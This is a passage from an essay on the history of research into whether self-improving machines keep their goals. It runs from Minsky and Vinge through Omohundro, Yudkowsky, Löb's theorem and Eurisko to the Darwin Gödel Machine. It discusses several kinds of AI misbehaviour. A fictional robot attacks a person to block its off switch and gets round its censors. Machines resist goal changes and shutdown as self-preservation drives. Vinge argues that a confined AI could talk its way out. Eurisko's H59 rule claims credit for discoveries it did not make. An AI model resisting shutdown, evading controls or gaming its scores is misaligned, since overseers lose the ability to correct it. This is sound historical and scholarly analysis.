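Minsky wrote in his afterword that the "ultimate risk" comes when people design goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. "The slightest accident of careless design" could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. This is the strongest candidate for a published statement of the problem before the 1990s. Minsky put self-improvement, goals and danger together in two sentences, while Good had left the aim of serving human beings out of his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion.

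But Minsky blamed the design, and did not say that a well-designed machine might lose its goal as it improves. In most of his examples, the machines keep their goals. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* protect people from themselves, and HAL, the computer in *2001*, puts the mission ahead of the crew, so both still pursue a recognisable version of the job that people gave them.

The exception is Vinge's Mailman, which Minsky said has "motives of its very own". Minsky's "Society of Mind" version of the epilogue (1984) uses almost the same wording. In another version, the Mailman evolves new ambitions, which would be a change of goal. Minsky touched on the idea only briefly, and Vinge's story does not support him, because the agency built in the Mailman's ambition.

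Minsky's next paragraph comes closer. At the end of the story, Erythrina, who is old and ill, adapts what is left of the Mailman to hold her personality, and moves a little more of herself into it each time she goes online. Minsky asked what such an enormously enhanced being would share with the woman it came from. This is nearly the checking question, but he asked it about a person. To answer it, he turned to how little people know of their own minds, and he never applied the question to the self-improving programs of the previous paragraph.

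### Solomonoff and Moravec

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on the theory of machine learning since the 1950s, gave the explosion its first equations a year after Minsky's afterword. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed milestones for the field, including a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. He then asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on machine scientists. Then

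dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first equation, cheaper computing buys more machine scientists for the same money. By the second, more scientists make computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. With *R* = 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the original community's capacity, it takes about 11 years. Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought a hundredfold growth in that time very likely.

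The equations assume that every machine scientist works on making computers cheaper. If half of them worked on something else, and people kept buying more machine scientists at the same rate, the infinity would come after about 14 years instead of 11. Solomonoff could therefore leave goals out of his model and still get almost the same forecast. But the difference in goals would matter a great deal to people, who would be paying for an enormous scientific community without knowing what half of it was doing.

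Solomonoff's two proposals for safety deal with other problems. He suggested that machines should explain each new technology, and wrote that people would be foolish to use any they could not understand. He was thinking of inventions like lasers and nuclear power, but the same rule applied to a newly designed machine would answer the checking question, with people doing the checking.

The other proposal concerns a machine that predicts the results of social policies. Sometimes a prediction comes true because people hear it, and several different predictions might each come true this way, including one in which many people get hurt and another in which nobody does. The machine would then need "ethical guidelines" to choose between them, or a person would have to choose. Even a machine built only to tell the truth therefore raises the question of initial goals, since it would need to prefer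 some true predictions to others. Solomonoff did not say how later machines would get the same guidelines.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had less reason to want guidelines passed on, because he expected machines to abandon human purposes and was content with that. In *Mind Children* (1988) he called future machines the children of our minds. He wrote that people would benefit from their work for a while, but that sooner or later the machines would "seek their own fortunes", as natural children do, and their human parents would fade away.

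Moravec's comparison can also support a more cautious view. Parents may be glad when a daughter chooses a different career but horrified if she becomes a murderer, so most of them want some values to last and others to change. Someone would have to decide which values should last and find a way to pass them on. Moravec did not need such a method because he welcomed the divergence as a whole. He also left open whether the machines would welcome divergence in their own successors. A machine pursuing its own goals might object to building a better one with different goals.

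### Vinge's singularity

Vinge returned to the subject in an essay for a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the new minds to create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals. He thought Good had captured the essence of this runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

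Most of what Vinge wrote about safety concerns control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For each of the masters' days, the prisoner has more than 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that will also set him free.

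Vinge thought that built-in rules, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, would fail for a different reason. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition among people would favour the dangerous machines. This is a selection argument like Moore's, except that buyers and governments do the selecting. It implies that even if a machine passed on its rules perfectly, its owners might replace it with one that had none.

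Vinge still hoped that people could influence the outcome by setting the initial conditions, though, as with starting an avalanche, it may be hard to know which push is right. The best result he could imagine was that people would become their own successors by extending their minds. This led him to a question about goals, because he argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, and he wondered how much "fellow-feeling" the enlarged mind could still have for its original self.

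Vinge answered that the later being would certainly be everything the original was, and much more. This assumes that growth only adds to a mind. A person who learns a great deal usually gives up some old wishes, and the enlarged mind might keep every memory of its former self but care about none of the same things. Like Minsky, Vinge asked the question about an enhanced human being, but not about the machine-designing machines he had described earlier in the same essay.

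### The robot that was afraid to learn

Minsky had put it to a machine the year before, in two unpublished chapters he wrote for *The Turing Option* (1992), a novel with Harry Harrison. Minsky supplied the technical ideas for the novel, in which a young programmer, Brian, builds a robot. In the unpublished chapters, the robot, Robin, first has a series of breakdowns that illustrate how hard it is to control a machine by giving it rules.

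During a chess game, Robin gives itself the top-level goal of letting nothing interfere with play, and slashes Brian's arm as he reaches for the off switch. Brian then adds a censor that blocks any harmful action. Robin gets round it by first welding a plate over the switch and then wiring the switch to a high voltage, which the censor no longer recognises as dangerous. Brian then lets the censor use all of Robin's intelligence. The censor now recognises that almost any object could hurt someone, so Robin blunts the tools, cuts up the cables and welds everything loose into one lump.

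Next, Brian installs programs that combine pieces of old programs into new ones, keep those that work best, and spend some of their time improving themselves. Within days Robin has done the equivalent of 55 years of thinking, and Brian understands perhaps a tenth of the software. Robin then stops, having moved its active goals into memory that it cannot change. It agrees to talk only after arranging to erase whatever it learns from the conversation. If it went on learning, it explains, "I might modify my goals". It cannot predict the result, and everything that now seems good to it might then seem bad.

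Both the choosing question and the checking question appear here, nine years before researchers took up the subject seriously. Robin judges its possible later selves by the values it has now, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does, and refuses to become one that might not share them. It expects more learning to improve it but sees no way to be sure. It admits that change feels entirely pleasant while it is happening, and says that this is what scares it. Good had recommended gradual self-improvement to a machine that feared losing its job, but Robin sees that a machine might approve of every small step and still end up with values it would have rejected at the start.

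Robin would prefer to plan changes consistent with its present values, and Minsky's characters look for a way to allow that. Making the goals impossible to erase would leave Robin too rigid. Brian complains that Robin either gets around anything weaker or turns it into a ban on all change. They settle on a version of Freud's superego, a part of the mind that stores ideals in almost unchangeable memory and stays hidden from the other parts so that they cannot switch it off. Brian will supply the ideals because Robin cannot supply its own. It can justify a goal only by appealing to a higher one, and it always reaches a goal that has none above it.

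The earlier breakdowns suggest a weakness in this plan. When Brian made the censor more intelligent, the rule against harming people stayed the same, but the censor found more ways to apply it, and Robin wrecked the laboratory. A superego could likewise keep Brian's ideals unchanged while Robin, as it grew more intelligent, interpreted them in new and unwelcome ways. Minsky's characters do not discuss this possibility before Robin announces that it will install the superego itself.

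Harrison and the publisher's editor thought the chapters would slow the story down. Minsky disagreed at first but later decided they had been right. He put the text on a server at MIT, with instructions for where to insert it in the novel.

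## The question stated and formalised, 2001–2013

Robin, the robot in Minsky's unpublished chapters, stopped learning because its later self might have different goals. Between 2001 and 2010, several researchers developed this concern into an argument about machines in general. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why a machine that relies on formal proof may be unable to determine whether its successor can be trusted.

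### Why a machine would normally keep its goal

Suppose a program ranks its possible actions by a utility function *U*, the number of chess games won. Building a successor is one of those actions, so the program ranks successors by *U* too. It has two designs of equal ability. The first values only chess and would win 1,000 games. The second also values checkers, divides its time between the two, and would win 600 games of chess and 900 of checkers. The program builds the first because *U* counts only chess wins, though the second design might do better by a standard that also counted checkers.

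More generally, if two successors have the same abilities and beliefs, the one that acts to maximise *U* cannot have a lower expected *U* than one that maximises something else. The same reasoning applies when someone else proposes the change of goal. In an example from Self-Aware Systems, a chess robot resists people who try to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

But this shows only that the program prefers a successor with its own goal when other things are equal. If the design that likes checkers ran much faster and would win 1,200 games of chess, the program should build that one. It should also accept a considerable risk of losing its goal. Suppose it expects to win 700 games as it is, and could replace itself with a version that would win 1,000. There is a 20% chance that a design fault will give the new version some other goal, in which case it will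 win none. The upgrade is worth 800 expected wins, which is more than 700, so the program accepts.

If every later version gets a similar offer, ten upgrades multiply the expected number of wins by 3.8 but leave only an 11% chance that the goal has survived. A program that foresaw all ten upgrades would still take them, though its owner might much prefer one that stopped at 700 wins. So a machine that wants to keep its goal can reason correctly and still probably lose it.

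### Exceptions to the argument

Omohundro gave three exceptions in his 2008 lecture, all of which arise because a machine has to store its utility function physically. In one, the utility function refers to itself. If a machine's utility is the length of time its stored utility function equals zero, it should set the function to zero. In another, the function takes up so much memory that the machine gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thought these two cases unlikely in practice.

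He found the third more interesting, and credited it to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival threatens to wreck the chess program's computers unless it hands over half of them. A program whose only goal is to win at chess should comply, since winning 500 games is better than winning none, and the rival knows this. But if the program first rewrites its utility function to value revenge on anyone who harms it, and lets the rival inspect the new code, the rival has no reason to make the threat. The program keeps all its computers and wins 1,000 games, so its original goal gave it a reason to change goals.

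Yudkowsky (2001) had pointed out another limit in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The argument assumes a goal that requires continuing work. If a machine's goal is to do something once, and nothing can later undo it, after doing it the machine has no reason to care whether it or any successor continues to exist. A machine built to shut itself down has no reason to preserve itself either.

People often cite "wireheading" as a further exception. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. A chess program that increases its win counter without playing had the counter as its goal all along, so it is not a real exception. The hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described is a real exception, because it changes its goal. The two machines might look the same from outside, since both counters would go up and neither machine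 would play chess.

### Machines with no written goal

Everything so far assumes that the machine has a utility function, which many machines lack. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro argued that they would acquire one. He claimed that self-improvement pushes a machine of any design towards the rational agent that von Neumann and Morgenstern had described in the 1940s, because every departure from that model wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving in circles and using up petrol.

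Evolution removes such faults only in situations that actually occur. Omohundro gave the example of a bird that attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month. Evolution had not corrected this behavior because the bird's ancestors had not had to deal with bumpers. He argued that a self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses before anything exposed them. Von Neumann had kept his theory of utility separate from his theory of automata, and Omohundro was now applying the theory of utility to a machine that rewrites itself.

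From the same starting point he derived what he called drives, which are subgoals that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to adopt. In the 2007 talk there were four:

- **efficiency**, or getting more done with the same resources;
- **self-preservation**, because a machine that someone has switched off wins no games;
- **acquisition** of matter, energy, space and time;
- **creativity**, or finding new ways to raise its utility.

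Omohundro treated keeping the goal as part of self-preservation. A damaged utility function would make the machine work against its present goal for the rest of its existence, so he expected the machine to store protected copies of the function. He also thought forbidding self-improvement would be hopeless, because the machine would look for a way around any barrier. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second machine to do the work.

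The philosopher Adam Bales examined the step from wasted resources to a utility function in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and concluded that the argument fails as it stands. One way it could fail is that the traveller with circular preferences can adopt a rule never to return to a city it has left, which avoids the loop and its losses without giving the traveller a utility function.

Even if machines do tend to acquire explicit goals, making an implicit goal explicit is risky. Omohundro expected a machine to work out what its goals are before it changes anything else, so that later versions can serve them. But as Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis example showed, the same behaviour usually fits several goals. A chess program trained on thousands of won games might write down "win", "win quickly" or "reach positions like the ones in training", and all three would fit everything it has done so far.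 Its successors will protect whichever formula it chooses, so if it chooses wrongly, the original goal is lost before the machine has started to defend it.

Learning causes a similar difficulty. When Yudkowsky (2013) announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* on a forum, one commenter noted that a top-level goal makes sense only given certain beliefs, and that beliefs change. A machine built in the Middle Ages to keep the crystal spheres of heaven turning would eventually learn that the spheres don't exist. It could give up, maintain the orbits of the planets, or build some spheres and turn them. The original goal doesn't determine which of these would count as keeping it. The mathematician Olle Häggström looked for weak points in the whole theory of machine motives in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018).

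### Yudkowsky on what a successor should inherit

Yudkowsky was a self-taught researcher who had helped found the Singularity Institute. He used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and continues to do so after becoming far more intelligent than they are. He answered the question of why a machine able to rewrite itself would not rewrite its goals by arguing that a Friendly machine would not want to. It expects its actions to follow from its goals, so it can foresee that adding an unfriendly goal would probably lead to unfriendly events, which it considers undesirable.

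He also concluded that rules imposed by designers may not last, because a self-modifying machine keeps a feature of its own design only if it judges the feature desirable by its current goals. Otherwise it may discard the feature as dead code. For example, special code could make a young machine believe the sky is green whatever its cameras show. The code would work until the machine started to examine its own beliefs, noticed the anomaly and corrected it. He thought the machine would also remove a rule against harming people if it had no reason of its own to want the rule. This explains why Robin kept getting round Brian's censors.

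Yudkowsky also saw that survival is a special case of goal preservation. He wrote that a typical goal system calls for a future that contains a capable machine with the same goals, and that "personal continuity doesn't enter into it". A machine from another star would do just as well if it had the same goals.

But Yudkowsky put "preserving the current supergoal content" on a list of tendencies that designers should avoid. To show how a goal can rest on a factual belief, he imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. If programmers from the right-hand party build a traffic controller whose top goal is to keep cars on the right, but the left is safer, a controller that protects its goal will pass the mistake to every successor. Yudkowsky wanted a machine that would treat the programmers'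 instructions as evidence of what they were after, and correct the instructions when they were mistaken.

Letting the machine correct its own instructions solves part of the initial-goal question, since the programmers no longer have to get everything right. But the machine must still preserve the standard it uses to make corrections, such as having fewer accidents. If a successor loses that standard, its corrections will go wrong too, so the argument for preserving the goal also applies to the standard. Yudkowsky acknowledged this danger in a footnote, where he wrote that a machine would notice and fix most bad habits, but that a bad habit in the decisions that change the goal system itself could realistically lead to catastrophe.

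### The Gödel machine and Bostrom's paperclips

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which would keep its goal because of how it checks changes to itself. One part of its software deals with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs about the machine's own code. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but it must first prove that making the change now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search for something better.

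The proof uses the machine's current utility function. If that function counts chess wins, the machine can double the speed of its move generator once it proves that doing so will lead to more wins. It can add an interest in checkers only if it proves that this too will lead to more chess wins, which it could do only in odd cases like Shulman's. Schmidhuber was looking for the best possible way to improve a program, and protecting the goal was a by-product.

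A Gödel machine can't adopt a change to itself unless it can prove that the change is an improvement. Even if a change had won every one of a million test games, the machine couldn't use it without a proof. Nobody had built a Gödel machine by 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers mentioned the idea in a footnote and saw large practical obstacles to using one. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced the proof with tests.

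Also in 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a short paper on the ethics of advanced artificial intelligence that stated the preservation argument simply. He argued that a superintelligent machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, just as a friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. The argument holds for any goal, and Bostrom's other example was a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. The argument does not rule out either machine's goal changing by accident.

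### Chalmers on values across generations

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's argument for the intelligence explosion as numbered premises and asked where each might fail. Good's premises showed only that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, so Chalmers concluded that superintelligence would come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a machine from using its abilities. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might not want to build such machines, and the machines might realise that building successors is not in their interests.

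He then wrote that even if people approve of the first machine's values, there is no guarantee that those values "will be preserved all the way" to superintelligence. He gave two reasons. First, a machine might care about passing on its values but care about something else more. In a crisis, for example, it might have to build a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. The machine would make this trade-off knowingly, as in the case of the 20% risk. Second, even if every machine tries to preserve its values, building or improving a successor may have unforeseen consequences.

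Chalmers also raised an objection from moral philosophy. On a view that goes back to David Hume, a mind can want anything, however rational it is. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a more intelligent successor might reject its maker's values as irrational. The preservation argument would then fail, and no engineering could fix it, because the successor could not be both that intelligent and obedient. This might be welcome, because Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, but was not certain.

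He suggested, among other things, a slow version of the explosion, in which designers give the first machines a strong dislike of creating further ones so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. Good had treated a machine's reluctance to build others as a minor obstacle, but here it became a safety measure. Omohundro would have doubted that it could work, since a machine may find a way round an aversion. Omohundro's objection is strongest against an aversion to one particular act, such as editing a file. If the machine gives a low value to any future that contains a new machine, no matter who builds it or how, it has no reason to look for a way round, and by the preservation argument it will try to keep that value. The designers would, however, have to define "new machine" very carefully.

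For the longer term, Chalmers suggested ensuring, as far as possible, that the first machines share our values, then letting them work out how best to pass those values on.

### Who had read whom

Most of these writers knew one another's work, and many of the connections run through the Singularity Institute.

Yudkowsky had come to the subject as a teenager by reading Vinge. He circulated the first version of his text in April 2001 with a message headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and the June edition opens with praise from Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The argument soon reached other projects. *Novamente goal system*, a mailing-list post about an AI system called Novamente, credits Yudkowsky. It describes his worry that nothing guarantees friendliness will survive repeated self-modification, and his answer that a machine whose chief goal is friendliness will modify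 itself with that goal in mind. Novamente's goals did not form a hierarchy like those Yudkowsky had described, so the post had to consider whether the argument still applied.

Bostrom listed *Creating Friendly AI* among his references. Schmidhuber drew on a different source, Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, for the idea of a machine that refers to itself. He had been writing about programs that improve their own learning since his 1987 student thesis.

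It is unclear whether Omohundro had thought of the drives before he met anyone from the institute. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build self-improving software, and his main tool came from economics. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he asks whether such systems will "behave as intended even after many generations of self-improvement", which is almost exactly the question of goal preservation. But he presented the paper in September 2007 at the institute's own conference, where he quoted Good's sentence about the last invention and noted that Yudkowsky had already mentioned it. (He too left out the proviso about docility.) The institute interviewed him the following month, according to *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), a page on his website. By March 2008, he had added to the paper after comments from Shulman and others.

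Chalmers was more explicit. He had been interested in these ideas since he was a student and first heard the word "singularity" in 1997, but an invitation to the institute's 2009 conference spurred him to think further. He thanks Shulman again, along with Michael Vassar, then the institute's president. One note refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a much longer treatment of how to constrain a machine's values, and also cites Omohundro. Chalmers remarks that Good's article was largely unappreciated in its day and that most of the later discussion took place outside universities. A later section considers whether anyone would have asked the question without this circle.

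### Löb's theorem

In 2004 Yudkowsky still thought that keeping some well-defined part of a goal system fixed through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory. The draft he announced in June 2013, which he had worked on with Herreshoff, describes an obstacle. The mathematicians Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano had helped refine the draft at a workshop in November 2012. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

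Researchers used formal proof because small risks accumulate over many self-modifications. If each modification has one chance in 1,000 of ruining the goal, independently of the others, the chance that the goal survives 5,000 modifications is less than 1%. Testing leaves some risk of this kind at every modification. A proof can be wrong only if the axioms are wrong or the machine fails to run the program as written, and the risk of wrong axioms doesn't grow with the number of modifications because every proof relies on the same axioms.

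So let *T* be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. You would expect *T* to be able to vouch for itself by proving, for any statement *P*, that if *T* proves *P* then *P* is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do this only in a trivial way:

> If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*.

In other words, *T* can vouch for its proofs of *P* only if it can prove *P* anyway. The argument is short:

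1. By a method of Gödel's, construct a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
2. Suppose *T* proves *S*. It can check that proof, so it also proves "*T* proves *S*". From the two together, *T* proves *P*.
3. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
4. We assumed that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". With step 3, this gives "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
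5. But that is *S*. So *T* does prove *S*, and by step 2 it proves *P*.

If *P* is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a system which proves that its proofs of "0 = 1" are trustworthy will also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, as Gödel had already shown.

### Why a machine cannot vouch for its own kind

Suppose a chess program has a won position. To be certain of winning, it makes a move only if it has a proof in *T* that the move keeps the win. It could hand the game to a faster successor that uses the same *T* and follows the same rule. Trusting the successor, in LessWrong's definition, means having a formal proof that whatever the successor concludes will be true.

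1. The old program cannot work out the successor's moves in advance. (Von Neumann had remarked that complicated automata are easier to build than to predict.) It needs an argument that covers all of them.
2. It can prove that the successor will make a move only if *T* proves that the move keeps the win.
3. To conclude that the move really will keep the win, it also needs to know that if *T* proves this about a move, it is true. It needs this for every move the successor might make.
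4. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove that only for moves that *T* can already prove to be safe.
5. So the old program would have to find a separate proof for every move the successor might make, and the successor was supposed to save it that work.

The successor has the same goal, axioms and caution as the old program, and there is nothing wrong with it. The old program relies on proofs in *T* every time it acts, but it never has to prove that relying on them is safe. It does have to prove this before it can approve a later version of itself, or another machine, that also relies on proofs in *T*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Schmidhuber's machine would meet it too, whenever the benefit of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version will find.

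The obstacle affects only the checking question. In this example, the old program aims for a successor with its own goal and has one, but it can't prove that the arrangement will work.

### A remedy and what it costs

One way out is to give the successor a weaker system. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let *T*<sub>2</sub> add the same assumption about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A program that uses *T*<sub>5</sub> can fully trust a successor that uses *T*<sub>4</sub>, because *T*<sub>5</sub> includes the assumption that whatever *T*<sub>4</sub> proves is true. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, since neither system includes that assumption about itself.

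But each generation must then use a weaker system than the last, so each machine can prove less than its maker even though it plays better chess. A line of machines that starts at *T*<sub>5</sub> reaches *T*<sub>0</sub> after five generations, and the last machine cannot approve a better one. Starting at *T*<sub>100</sub> only delays this outcome.

The draft contains technical methods that avoid the running down, although it says they address the underlying puzzles only in part. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, a plainer summary written later in 2013, proposed a simpler method, in which each machine would require only that its successor never act without a proof in *T* and never build a machine free of this restriction. That is fairly easy to check, but as the commenter saw, no machine in the line could then improve its logic. The parent would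 also be checking only that its successor follows the rule, without having proved that the rule leads to a win.

Real machines have to deal with probabilities, and the draft offers only a very crude extension to them. In logic, a theorem stays proved however much you learn afterwards. A program can therefore let one part of itself suggest plans and another part check them, and nothing the suggesting part knows will overturn a valid proof. By contrast, a plan's chance of success may drop from 90% to 10% when one more fact comes in, and the successor will know many facts that its maker does not.

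Limited computing power makes the problem worse, because a real machine can't find the best possible successor. If it accepts any that is good enough, it may accept some rather poor ones. Schmidhuber's criterion for switching was meant to deal with this, but Yudkowsky thought it did not specify clearly enough what the machine compares.

### What later work achieved, and the doubts

The institute, by then called MIRI, kept working on the problem. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* made it one of four topics under highly reliable agents and called it Vingean reflection, after Vinge. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Over time, the procedure learns to trust its own later probabilities, whereas a machine that uses *T* cannot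 trust its own proofs in roughly the same way. But the procedure covers a machine's beliefs, not its actions, and it needs far more computing time than any real machine has.

By 2019, Demski and Garrabrant were treating the problem in *Embedded Agency* as one of several that arise because an agent is part of the world it acts on and has to reason about itself as it would about any other physical thing. Some work on tiling continues. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of research notes, considers an agent that can only estimate what its later self will choose. An error in the estimate carries over into the guarantee without growing, so if the estimate is off by at most 0.01, no self-modification can look better than staying the same by more than 0.01. But the guarantee never becomes complete unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

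Some people doubted from the start that this work would matter. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, one commenter argued that you could just as well model a self-improving machine as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. The commenter suggested that there were perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The commenter thought it better to wait until people knew what advanced machines would look like, and meanwhile to help thoughtful people into positions of influence.

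Yudkowsky agreed that the draft was very far from how a realistic machine would work. He compared it to describing a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a program is no use in a tournament, but anyone who can't describe it has not understood the game. He also said he would welcome a paper on how an economy could build another economy that kept the same basic prices. The chess comparison is a fair defence of starting with an idealised problem. But it doesn't show that this idealisation keeps the features that will matter, and Yudkowsky admitted he could not be certain that it did.

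In October 2013 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and MIRI's director to discuss their strategy. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky began by saying that the researchers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often told him something MIRI was doing was a bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, whose training methods have little to do with proofs.

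A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later appeal for people to work on tiling, raised a more specific doubt. The commenter accepted that the Löbian obstacle matters for a machine that rewrites itself completely on its way to superintelligence, but preferred to assume that the topmost layer of the learning method never changes while everything below it grows very powerful. Such a machine never has to approve a new version of the layer that does the approving. But that layer can't improve either, so people have to get it right at the start, as Brian had to when he supplied the ideals for Robin's superego.

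## Programs that rewrote themselves, from Eurisko to the agents of 2026

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was trying to automate discovery when he wrote Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules. His *EURISKO* (1983) describes what happened when it did. One rule began to collect credit for discoveries it had not made, so by 1982 Lenat had added a top layer that the program could not change. The question of goals came up only because he had a fault to fix.

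### Eurisko's rules and their scores

Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as that an operation which has often succeeded is worth generalising. Lenat's previous program, AM, had applied a fixed stock of heuristics to elementary mathematics, and it stalled when its discoveries became too complicated for those heuristics. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same format as everything else, from sets of numbers to spaceships, so it could apply any heuristic to another and produce an altered version.

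Eurisko checked the new versions by using them. A heuristic called H12 applied only when several conditions held at once, and another heuristic changed the "and" between the conditions to "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change, including one against ever making that substitution again. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked.

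Every heuristic had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which was supposed to reflect how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko chose heuristics with a higher Worth. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly rose to 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, so he monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

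Suppose, with invented figures, that a heuristic's Worth is the average score of the conjectures that bear its name. A heuristic that helps to produce ten conjectures, two scoring 900 and eight scoring 200, has a Worth of 340. H59 helps to produce none, but it adds its name only to conjectures that have already scored 900 or more, so its Worth cannot fall below 900.

Lenat found this kind of trick very hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify.

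H59 raises the selection part of the copying question. Eurisko generated variants and favoured those that scored well, and signing other rules' conjectures turned out to be an easy way to score well, even though nothing in the program ranked credit above discovery. Lenat's remedy resembles the superego that Minsky later gave the robot Robin, a store of ideals that the rest of the mind can't reach. But it protects the scoring rule only from tampering, so if the rule rewards the wrong thing, it will go on doing so.

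In another domain, Lenat welcomed the same behaviour. Eurisko designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, under changed rules, largely by finding loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A search that is good at finding loopholes in the rules of a game will also find them in the rules that score the search. Lenat could encourage the first without the second only by putting some code out of the program's reach.

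He reports an even stranger bug, in which Eurisko acquired a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and "luckily" Eurisko deleted it among the first. If Eurisko had deleted them in a different order, it might have thrown away most of what it had learned.

Lenat also left the question of who controlled Eurisko to rules the program could rewrite. Eurisko put a user's request on its task list with a very high but not infinite priority, and it dealt with interruptions quickly "only due to courtesy (as defined by rules)". Some users, such as mathematicians, disliked a program that kept the initiative, so Eurisko would simulate being subservient for them. None of this was dangerous in 1983, because the program still depended heavily on Lenat. During the fleet design, he went through its results about every 12 hours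 of running time, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He claimed 60% of the credit for the first tournament win. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the loop that chose its next task, but every attempt produced bugs, which he put down partly to its poor grasp of programming.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models are much better programmers than Eurisko was, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used one to build a practical variant of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's machine may change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system tests changes instead. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

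Their program starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some code that gives the model tools and tells it how to work. The model never changes. The agent rewrites only the code around it, in a loop:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
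3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents go on to a larger set.
5. Any agent that runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

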